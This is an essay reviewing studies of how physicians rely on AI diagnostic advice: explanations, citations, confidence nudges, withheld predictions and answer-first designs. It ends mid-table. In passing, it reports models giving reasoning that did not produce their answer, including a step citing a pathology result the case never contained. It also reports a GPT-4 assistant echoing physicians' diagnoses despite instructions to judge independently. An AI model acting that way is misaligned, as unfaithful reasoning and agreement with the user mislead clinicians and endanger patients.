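
In the verbal task, explanations by GPT-5 raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%. About a third of that gain came from corrected errors. Students did better with GPT-5's explanations than with ones written by human experts. In the visual task, explanations by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, helped no more than the answer alone, and the differences in the table were not significant.

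The contrast is consistent with how hard each kind of explanation is to check, since a reader can test a verbal argument line by line but has to translate a verbal account of a picture back into the picture. Cohen and colleagues caution that the tasks also used different models. The paper also gives an identical test result for accuracy and for corrected errors in the verbal task, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. Radiology lies somewhere between these tasks. The quiz cases came with written descriptions that often contained the decisive findings, so checking the reasoning was probably easier than it would be with an unreported scan.

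### When the stated reasons did not produce the answer

A physician who checks a model's reasoning may assume that the answer followed from it. In the eye case, the reasoning text gives the diagnosis first and the reasons afterwards. A language model writes one word at a time, so those reasons cannot have led to a diagnosis it had already written. One step is labeled "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description contains no pathology result, only a statement that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis.

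Reasoning that comes before an answer can also be unreliable because it can strongly influence the answer without logically supporting it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a small model correct reasoning steps followed by a false final answer, and the model repeated the false answer in 63% of 500 trials. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into three models' reasoning. The share of responses with an element that the models normally almost always included then fell by 73 to 92 percentage points.

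Fok and Weld think an explanation that others can verify is useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. People, too, often reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it afterwards. If a model describes a mass and the radiologist finds it on the scan, the radiologist has learned something about the patient. Likewise, in the interviews and evaluations for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological disease that most of the participating analysts had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent. A physician who judged the answer by the reasoning would have rejected a correct diagnosis.

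Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, worry about readers who don't verify anything. Sentences such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise" make a system seem to deliberate like a person. They argue that this makes deference possible, and that people defer when the system also has a reputation for superior knowledge, since they don't defer to everyone who can think. They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers. The paper contains no experiment, and the radiology results don't support so strong a remedy, because giving radiologists the model's reasoning did not increase their adherence to wrong diagnoses.

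Experiments with other users partly support this worry. Participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) judged whether a model's answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgement. Explanations led them to accept more answers. Those who saw the model's reasoning accepted 64.5%, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. That share was lowest when the explanation covered both the merits and the faults of an answer. People's preference for a format is also a poor guide to its value. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study with 50 participants, found that the formats people preferred, those that helped them verify answers and those that led to well-judged trust were not the same.

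### Physicians with newer models

Physicians have also been swayed by good reasons from models newer than the one in the radiology experiment. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time when given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was right 27% of the time when given the images themselves.

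Better explanations made readers more likely to accept the model's suggestions, whether right or wrong. For wrong suggestions, the odds ratio for acceptance was 1.71, enough to raise acceptance from, say, 40% to 53%. In one case, the correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour, with an explanation that scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

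The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad explanations to the same suggestion. A wrong diagnosis that nearly fits the images is easier to defend well, and radiologists might have found it convincing without an explanation. Still, the finding is consistent with the skin experiment, in which written rationales made lay people agree more with both right and wrong advice. It is also consistent with earlier work by Umerenkov and colleagues. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), they found that a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

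Citations might help, because a physician can check a claim against a published source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from a system built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout, along with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, regardless of whether they thought that answer was right. They could then change their own answers.

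Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they used the system's advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported it.

| Physician's first answer and system's answer | Citation seemed to support the system | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physician wrong, system right: adopted the system's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
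| Physician right, system wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

In the 15 cases where physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one that seemed supported, they had looked at the evidence, as designers hope they will. But this is a small number of cases, and the physicians may have accepted the system's answer first and then read an ambiguous passage as support for it, despite the instruction to judge the two separately.

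The experiment required physicians to assess every citation, which few people do unprompted. Warren and colleagues cite a study of question answering in which people opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the underlying documents.

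## Flagging or withholding doubtful advice

Explanations and citations leave physicians to work out for themselves whether advice is wrong. Software can instead flag advice that is probably wrong, or withhold it. Physicians then know when to be careful, even if they don't know why the system gave its answer. A trial in Pakistan suggests that even physicians who understand language models often miss errors without such help.

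### Trained physicians without a warning

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint that later appeared in *NEJM AI*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report the 44-physician trial from Sánchez's review. The physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They saw either ordinary advice or advice with planted errors in three of six cases. The advice came from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the physicians could choose whether to consult it. They had 75 minutes for the six cases.

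| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 |
| Accuracy of the final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 |

Both differences are statistically adjusted, which makes them larger than simple subtraction would. They still understate the effect of a single error, because the two groups saw the same advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those, their reasoning scores differed by about 28 points on the other three. Also, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only those physicians, their scores on the flawed cases fell by about 40 points.

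Both groups had ChatGPT's advice, however, so the 14 points are the gap between partly wrong advice and right advice, and some of that gap is help that the second group missed. If the physicians who saw errors scored 84.9% on the three cases with sound advice, they averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. If they would have scored 75% on those cases without ChatGPT, the errors lowered their score by 13 points. If they would have scored only 50%, even the flawed advice helped, perhaps because the rest of each recommendation was sound.

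The second possibility is plausible. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan that did include a group without a language model. Those physicians scored 42.6%, against 71.4% for physicians who had access to one. A score of 62% with flawed advice looks like an improvement over 42.6%. But the two trials tested different physicians, possibly on different cases, so the difference between these scores doesn't prove that flawed advice was better than none.

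The reasoning score also measures reasoning less than its name suggests. According to Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, a physician earned 18 points for the best final diagnosis and one point for each plausible alternative, each correct finding for or against a diagnosis, and each appropriate next step. For a physician who listed three diagnoses, with two findings for and two against each, the final diagnosis would account for half of a perfect score. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an entry for the same trial in a social-science registry, gives the final diagnosis only two points and the findings up to two points each. With those weights, the final diagnosis would account for about 6% of the same physician's score. If the researchers used the first scheme, the two rows of the table measure much the same thing.

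### Whether training helps

Neither the trial with planted errors nor the earlier trial had an untrained group, so neither can show whether training helped. The earlier trial's report still concluded that AI education is critical, but the 29-point gap between that trial's groups comes from access to a language model.

Comparing trials may offer some support for training. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' median score by only two points, far less than the gain among the trained physicians in Pakistan. But the physicians in Pakistan started from a much lower score, so they had more room to improve. If training did help them use good advice, it may have done so by making them more willing to follow advice in general, which would make errors more dangerous. The trained physicians also left plenty of good advice unused, since the model alone scored 11.5 points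 higher than they did with access to it.

Training may work better if people practise on the errors themselves. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits with a web application containing a chatbot. According to the article, research on automation bias at this stage of training remains limited. The same group in Lahore has since tried adding a warning to the training for qualified physicians.

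### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For all of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw a "nudge" consisting of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families, and it appeared as a number and a traffic-light colour.

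Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The difference is about half the 14 points that separated the groups in the first trial, but the comparison is rough because the trials involved different models and physicians.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry under the same title describes how the researchers planned to choose the colours. Red meant that the three models' average confidence rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was at or above that level but short of 100%, and green that all three ratings were 100%. If ChatGPT is usually right 85% of the time, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% produce a red light because they average 75%. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 70% average about 87%, so the light is orange even though one rating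 is well below 85%.

The registered aim was to improve physicians' performance on the flawed cases, but the 7.6-point difference combines flawed and sound cases. If the nudge had no effect when the advice was right, it raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. It could equally have raised scores by 7.6 points on both kinds of case, if an orange or green light persuaded physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored. A hospital would welcome either effect, but only the first is a reduction in automation bias.

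Such signals may have limited overall value. When Cohen and colleagues gave students visual puzzles, accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with each of four kinds of AI support. Showing the AI's probabilities had no significant advantage over the other three kinds, but the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest one.

### Scrutiny or deference to a second machine

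Physicians could have improved by examining the doubtful cases more carefully, or by letting the colour decide whether to accept the advice. The scoring gives some support to the first explanation, because a red light doesn't supply the right diagnosis. A physician who rejected the advice still had to find a better one and give findings for and against it. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis often replaced it with another wrong one. The higher scores in Lahore therefore suggest that at least some physicians did useful reasoning of their own after seeing the warning.

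They may still have relied on the light to decide when to do that work. A physician who studies every red case and accepts the advice in every green one without checking it is letting the system choose which cases get scrutiny. That could be reasonable, because attention is limited and focusing it where errors are most likely is better than spreading it evenly. But if physicians relax when they see green, they are more likely to miss errors in those cases than they were without the light.

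A trial could separate the two accounts by showing some misleading colours. Unlike physicians who followed the colour, those who checked the evidence would often keep right advice despite a red light and reject wrong advice despite a green one. It would also help to record how long physicians spent and what information they opened under each colour. Without such measures, the 7.6-point gain could reflect a mixture of both.

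The rating task was also easier than it would be in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, so the flawed recommendations were ones that a capable model would be unlikely to produce by itself, and other models could recognise them as odd. When a language model makes a natural mistake, perhaps because a case closely resembles a more common disease, other models may accept the same wrong diagnosis. The registry entry lists the planned raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. If the researchers kept to that plan, GPT-5.1 rated its own advice.

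An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose physicians catch 40% of the system's errors without a light, 80% when the light is red and 20% when it is green, because green makes them relax. Let *s* be the share of errors that the rating models also make, so that the light turns green. The share of errors that physicians catch is then

(1 − *s*) × 80% + *s* × 20%.

| Errors that the rating models share | Errors that physicians catch |
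|---:|---:|
| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 40% |
| 90% | 26% |

The light does more harm than good here once the raters share over two-thirds of the errors. The trial used planted errors, which probably puts it near the top of the table. A test with ChatGPT's unedited mistakes would show where ordinary use falls. Raters that work differently from a language model, such as a drug database, might share fewer of those mistakes.

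### Keeping the prediction off the screen

Selective prediction means withholding advice that is probably wrong, so that physicians cannot anchor on it, and telling them that it has been withheld. Developers usually evaluate it in simulations. They collect physicians' unaided decisions and the system's predictions on the same cases, then calculate how well the combination would do if physicians decided the withheld cases exactly as they did alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians actually decide those cases the same way.

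The trial, revised in 2026, follows the group's 2023 experiment with biased models and again concerns acute respiratory failure. It recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, about three-quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners or physician assistants. For each patient, the clinicians judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. A patient could have any combination of the three diseases, or none.

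Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the system's three predictions was marked for withholding. Nearly all the marked predictions were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and the other 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked ones. The table covers only the conditions with marked predictions. Its second row is for patients without the condition, and its third is for patients with it.

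| Treatment decisions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct overall | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding recovered five of the 12 points lost to wrong predictions. All of the recovery came from a drop in unnecessary treatments, which returned almost exactly to their original level. Missed treatments did not fall. Clinicians missed 41% of needed treatments when a wrong prediction rated pneumonia unlikely in a patient who had it, and 42% when they saw the deferral message instead, so the message apparently discouraged treatment as much as the wrong prediction did.

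Withholding wrong predictions increases missed treatments by 11 points compared with having no AI, a significant difference, but hardly at all compared with showing them. A hospital that already uses such a tool would give fewer unnecessary treatments if it hid the wrong predictions, and would miss about as many necessary ones. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool has more to worry about, because it would miss more necessary treatments than it does without AI. Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that delayed antibiotics can do serious harm, and they suggest that undertreatment may be worse than overtreatment in these patients.

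The five-point recovery is uncertain. The researchers tested each AI group's decisions against those made without AI, but did not report a test of one group against the other. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have affected the comparison with them, although it would have affected both groups alike.

Selective prediction did better in Jabbour and colleagues' results for diagnosis than in those for treatment. They had registered diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome before the experiment, but they put treatment decisions in the body of the paper because treatments are what affect patients. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the wrong predictions and 62% when the system withheld them. Clinicians missed 39% of diagnoses without AI and 46% after the deferral message, but this increase was not significant. The evidence that withholding makes clinicians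 overlook disease is therefore weaker for diagnosis than for treatment.

Physicians benefited less from having wrong predictions withheld than the overall figures suggest. Their treatment accuracy was 62% without predictions, 52% with wrong predictions and 54% when those predictions were withheld. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the figures were 66%, 48% and 61%. The study was too small to test such differences, but nothing in it suggests that longer medical training makes a deferral message easier to handle. Missed treatments rose by 10 or 11 points in both groups.

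### What the software knew

The researchers in this trial used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no hospital could do, so the system did not have to identify doubtful predictions itself. They also had it withhold a few correct predictions to make it less perfect. Of the 135 predictions, it withheld 28 and showed 107. According to an appendix, 10% of the withheld predictions and 91% of the shown ones were correct, so about 25 of the 28 withheld predictions were wrong and about ten wrong predictions were still shown. The main text says that the system withheld every wrong prediction, which is inconsistent with the 91% accuracy of those shown.

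Using the correct answers to decide when to withhold advice was a sensible way to study how clinicians react to a deferral message, because a poor mechanism would have mixed its own mistakes with theirs. But it also makes the results close to a best case for the software. A real system can use only signs of doubt, such as a score near 50, and these are absent when the model is confident but wrong. Such a system would show more of its errors and hide more of its good advice.

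Hiding good advice lowers accuracy, since clinicians did better with it. On the 107 predictions that everyone in the AI groups saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw all predictions and 83% in the group with selective prediction. Weighting these results by the number of predictions roughly estimates performance across all 45 patients.

| Treatment accuracy | 28 marked predictions | 107 other predictions | All 135, weighted |
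|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 62% | 76% | 73% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 81% | 75% |
| Marked predictions withheld | 55% | 83% | 77% |

By this estimate, selective prediction was the best of the three overall. The usual simulation, which assumes that clinicians handle withheld cases as they would without AI, would have put overall accuracy at nearly 79%, one to two points too high. That error is small, but it hides a shift towards undertreatment.

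The total number of missed treatments could have risen or fallen. The rate of missed treatments rose by 11 points where the system withheld its prediction and fell by four points elsewhere, from 15% to 11%, though that fall was not significant. If both figures are accurate, selective prediction would increase missed treatments overall if more than about 27% of the patients' treatable conditions were among the withheld predictions. A system that withholds advice more often is more likely to exceed that threshold.

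### Why clinicians may read silence as a negative finding

Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this misunderstanding. Before the AI cases, clinicians in the selective group had to choose the correct meaning of the deferral message from three options before they could continue. According to the correct option, the tool might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and the clinician should assess the condition without the tool. A clinician can answer correctly and still forget the answer a few cases later, or be influenced by the misunderstanding despite remembering it.

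One explanation the researchers offer is that clinicians take the lack of a prediction to mean the lack of a disease. Medical reports encourage this habit, since a radiologist who sees no fracture may not mention one. The drop in false diagnoses supports this explanation. When a condition was absent, clinicians wrongly diagnosed it 28% of the time without AI, but 21% of the time after a deferral message. They also missed more real disease after the message. Both changes would be expected if the message made clinicians generally less willing to diagnose the condition.

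Such an inference is sometimes reasonable. For example, a tool might give an answer for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 70% of patients without it. It would then give no answer for 10% of those with pneumonia and 30% of those without, so silence would be three times as common among patients without the disease. A physician who had put the chance of pneumonia at 50% should lower it to 25% after a silence. Clinicians in the trial had no such figures and were told to draw no conclusion from silence, but people who are used to tools that flag disease may assume that something similar holds.

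Another explanation is that the predictions still on the screen may have steered clinicians toward those diagnoses. If a tool rates heart failure likely and withholds its prediction for pneumonia, heart failure is the diagnosis that comes to mind. It also explains the breathlessness, so the clinician may stop there, although these patients often have more than one disease. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge things as likelier when they are easier to recall. In an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, the system showed either all of its output or none of it, and withholding did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. This is consistent with the idea that the problem lies in withholding only some predictions, but the two studies also differed in task and participants.

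If the explanation is right, a designer might hide all three predictions whenever one is doubtful, but this would remove good advice on the other two conditions. The designer could also keep the three conditions equally prominent and require a separate decision on the one whose prediction is withheld, much as some systems require a first answer before showing any advice. The trial tested neither change.

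Familiarity with decision support might also help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used it in practice, but by only two points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that experienced users may better understand a tool's weaknesses. But the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians, and the question about prior use referred to "a clinical decision support tool", which need not involve AI. A longer introduction to the deferral message might also have worked where one multiple-choice question did not.

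### A record on similar patients

Instead of showing a coloured warning or withholding its advice, a system could show how often it has been right about similar patients, which is more informative. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance in a study of 272 participants. Showing the system's performance on similar earlier cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, while stating its overall accuracy did not. This suggests that most of the Lahore nudge's effect came from the case-by-case rating rather than the statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests. But the abstract does not describe the participants as physicians, so the finding may not transfer to people with medical knowledge.

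A local record compares the system's past answers with what turned out to be true, so unlike ratings by other models, it would count a mistake against the system even if every language model makes it. Such a record might also have exposed the age-biased pneumonia model in the 2023 trial, because the model's record among patients aged 80 or over would have been poor.

Participants who saw the local record made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues infer that people learn how far to rely on a system more through exposure to its performance than through explanation. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, however, physicians still trusted a meaningless AI label after seeing 60 outcomes. Those physicians had to remember and compare the outcomes themselves, whereas a local record shows them already counted.

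The counting requires enough similar patients whose true diagnosis is known. If a system was right about 11 of the 20 most similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Widening the search to 200 patients narrows the range, but many of them will be less like the current patient. For rare diseases, where physicians most need to know whether to trust the advice, there may be fewer than 20 similar patients.

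## Deciding before seeing the advice

A warning or a deferral message helps only if the software can identify its doubtful answers. Having physicians decide before they see any advice avoids that requirement. Medicine already had cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which interrupt quick, intuitive judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions. They suspected that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead follow the system according to their general impression of its competence.

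### Three ways to slow people down

The 199 participants were lay people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. For each photograph of a meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swap it for one with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of meals and missed it in the rest.

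The AI's suggestions came with an explanation, which estimated how much carbohydrate each of four replacements would save and how similar it would taste. In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs worked differently:

- participants had to click a button to see the advice;
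- participants waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image;
- participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

The table shows how well participants identified the main source of carbohydrate.

| Measure | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
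| Followed the AI, AI wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but participants were still much less accurate on these meals than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so requiring a first answer had no clear advantage over a short wait.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because participants caught more of the AI's errors but benefited less from its good advice. When the AI was right, the averages imply that they were correct about 67% of the time with forcing designs and 72% with ordinary ones. The 19-point gain on wrong suggestions was much larger than this 5-point loss, which suggests some improvement in judgement, but right suggestions were three times as common.

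Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings only partly support this. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences were not statistically significant. The evidence for a trade-off comes mostly from correlations, in which participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. This may be because more trusting people follow more advice, whatever the design.

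The benefits also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call Need for Cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% in the half of the sample that scored higher on this trait. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The contrast was much weaker for identifying the main source of carbohydrate, where the higher-scoring half gained 21 percentage points and the other half gained 17. Although the higher-scoring half benefited more, it was the only one that trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

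### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared deciding before and after seeing the AI's advice among specialists, who have more expertise to defend than lay people choosing ingredients. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, read X-rays of 40 dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while the other eight recorded their own answers first and could then revise them. Researchers in Milan have made the same comparison with orthopaedists and radiologists.

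Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. Even when the AI disagreed with them, they changed only about 5% of their answers. Their final answers were almost the same as they would have given without AI, so the experiment comes close to comparing AI with no AI.

| Measure | AI from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
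| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, clearer findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, clearer findings | 62% | 66% |

Agreement was high in both groups mainly because only about 7% of the findings were present, so the radiologists and the AI usually both marked a finding absent. The last two rows cover findings on which radiologists tend to agree, where the correct answer is more certain. Seeing the AI's answers from the start seems to have helped radiologists when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, but the differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.

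The AI's influence can be tested better using the red triangle that appeared beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw the AI from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below this threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The triangle can explain little of that second rise, because these radiologists hardly revised anything after seeing it. The findings above the threshold were probably easier to see. The rise was 13 points larger in the first group, and this difference is a reasonable estimate of the triangle's effect.

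The AI influenced decisions less when findings were urgent. Radiologists who saw its advice from the start reported 76% of the flagged findings that were not urgent, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. For urgent findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation.

The researchers had expected that requiring a first answer would slow the radiologists down, but the two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image. Individual times varied so much, from about one minute to more than six, that the study could have missed a real difference. Radiologists who answered first also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is a drawback because the AI was 94% accurate overall, so its disagreement was a good reason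 to look again.

### When the AI reads the physician's answer

Physicians were more willing to revise in a trial where the AI commented on their reasoning. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The cases and scoring were the same as in the trial by Goh and colleagues, where access to ordinary GPT-4 had raised scores by only two points.

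Of the 70 physicians, 27 gave the case to the AI at the start and used its assessment while forming their own. The other 43 first worked with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which was supposed to assess the case independently before comparing the two sets of answers and criticising both.

| Way of working | Score | Average time per case |
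|---|---:|---:|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |

The first row shows the score of the 43 physicians before they consulted the AI. Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 3.0 points higher overall, but the difference was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher, which was significant. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, order made almost no difference to final accuracy.

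The 57-second difference in time was not significant either. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, so almost anything that led physicians to follow it more would have raised their scores. The trial had no planted errors and no separate results for wrong advice, so it cannot show whether answering first protected physicians from over-reliance. Among physicians who answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. They revised their answers far more than the veterinary radiologists did, perhaps because the AI discussed the physicians' own answers instead of displaying a triangle.

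But in the discussion, the AI apparently anchored on the physician's answers, although it was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases where the physician had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen any answers, its list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

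A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. If the physician's diagnosis is wrong, a second opinion that repeats it gives them less reason to reconsider than an independent one would. The obvious remedy is to withhold the physician's answers from the AI until it has recorded its own. Everett and colleagues tried to do this with an instruction, which was evidently not enough.

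### Suggestions before the first hypothesis

There is also evidence that advice can come too late. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) had 297 general practitioners in England diagnose nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The GPs read some background and the reason for the visit, then asked for any history, examination findings and test results they wanted.

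One group worked without support. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A third group gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of the diagnoses its questions had not ruled out. This group could then ask more questions and change its answer.

The GPs diagnosed 63% of cases correctly without support, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the early list was significantly better than no support. The evidence that it was better than the late list is weaker, because the researchers did not report a direct test and the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap.

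Kostopoulou and colleagues attribute the result to how diagnosis begins. Physicians think of a few possible diseases within seconds, and these guide what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A GP who suspects a chest infection may never ask the questions that would point to a clot in the lung. If a list shown later includes a clot, the GP has little evidence for it and already has a diagnosis that seems to fit. The researchers found no difference between the groups in the number of questions they asked or the time they took, but the GPs who saw the list early may still have asked different questions.

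The trial could not measure over-reliance, because the early list always included the correct diagnosis. The correct diagnosis was also always less common than its main competitor, so a GP's first thought was especially likely to be wrong. With more typical patients, a list of rarer diseases might help less and prompt unnecessary tests.

The early list also differed from the AI-first designs in the other experiments in that it contained an average of 17 diagnoses, in random order, and did not recommend any of them. This gives a physician more to consider without offering a single answer to anchor on. A system could show such a list at the start and hide its preferred diagnosis until the physician has chosen one, but none of these trials tested that combination.

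The timing of advice also matters because physicians may not ask for it. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a study in which junior doctors sought and examined a diagnostic system's advice only about 2% of the time. Their alternative is to trigger suggestions automatically from the patient's record and the reason for the visit. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) describe a prototype that they built into a commercial record system and tested with 34 GPs and actors playing patients.

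### When a firm first answer helps

Physicians who commit to an answer before seeing the advice are less likely to change it, because reopening a finished case takes effort and people tend to notice evidence that supports what they have already decided. This helps them resist wrong advice when their first answer was right, but also makes them less likely to accept a correction when it was wrong.

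Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated both effects from ten earlier datasets, four of them medical. When the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people kept their own answer 80% of the time. Some datasets did not include first answers, so for those the researchers inferred the rates by comparing people with and without advice.

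Whether such stubbornness helps depends on whether the physician or the system is right more often. Suppose a physician must decide whether moles are cancerous and is right in 70 of 100 cases, while the system is right in 80 and its errors are unrelated to the physician's. They disagree in 38 cases, and the system is right in 24 of those. A physician who never revises gets 70 right, one who always gives way gets 80, and one who revises at the rates above gets about 75. If the system were right in only 60 cases, always giving way would yield 60 correct answers, compared with 70 for never revising. Sticking to a first answer therefore helps most when the system is poor, or when a good system fails on a particular group of patients.

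### Combining the answers by rule

Berger and colleagues propose removing the revision step, so that no one has to work out whether the AI's advice is trustworthy. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a physician and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second physician decides the case without seeing the AI's answer.

With two possible answers, this amounts to a majority vote in which the third voter takes part only when needed. If *h* is the accuracy of each physician, *m* is the accuracy of the AI and all errors are independent, then

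accuracy = *h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h*.

The first term covers cases where the first physician and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second physician settles correctly. The results below are for the 100 moles, with the physicians right 70% of the time and the AI 80%.

| First physician and AI | Cases | Correct if the physician revises after advice | Correct under the rule |
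|---|---:|---:|---:|
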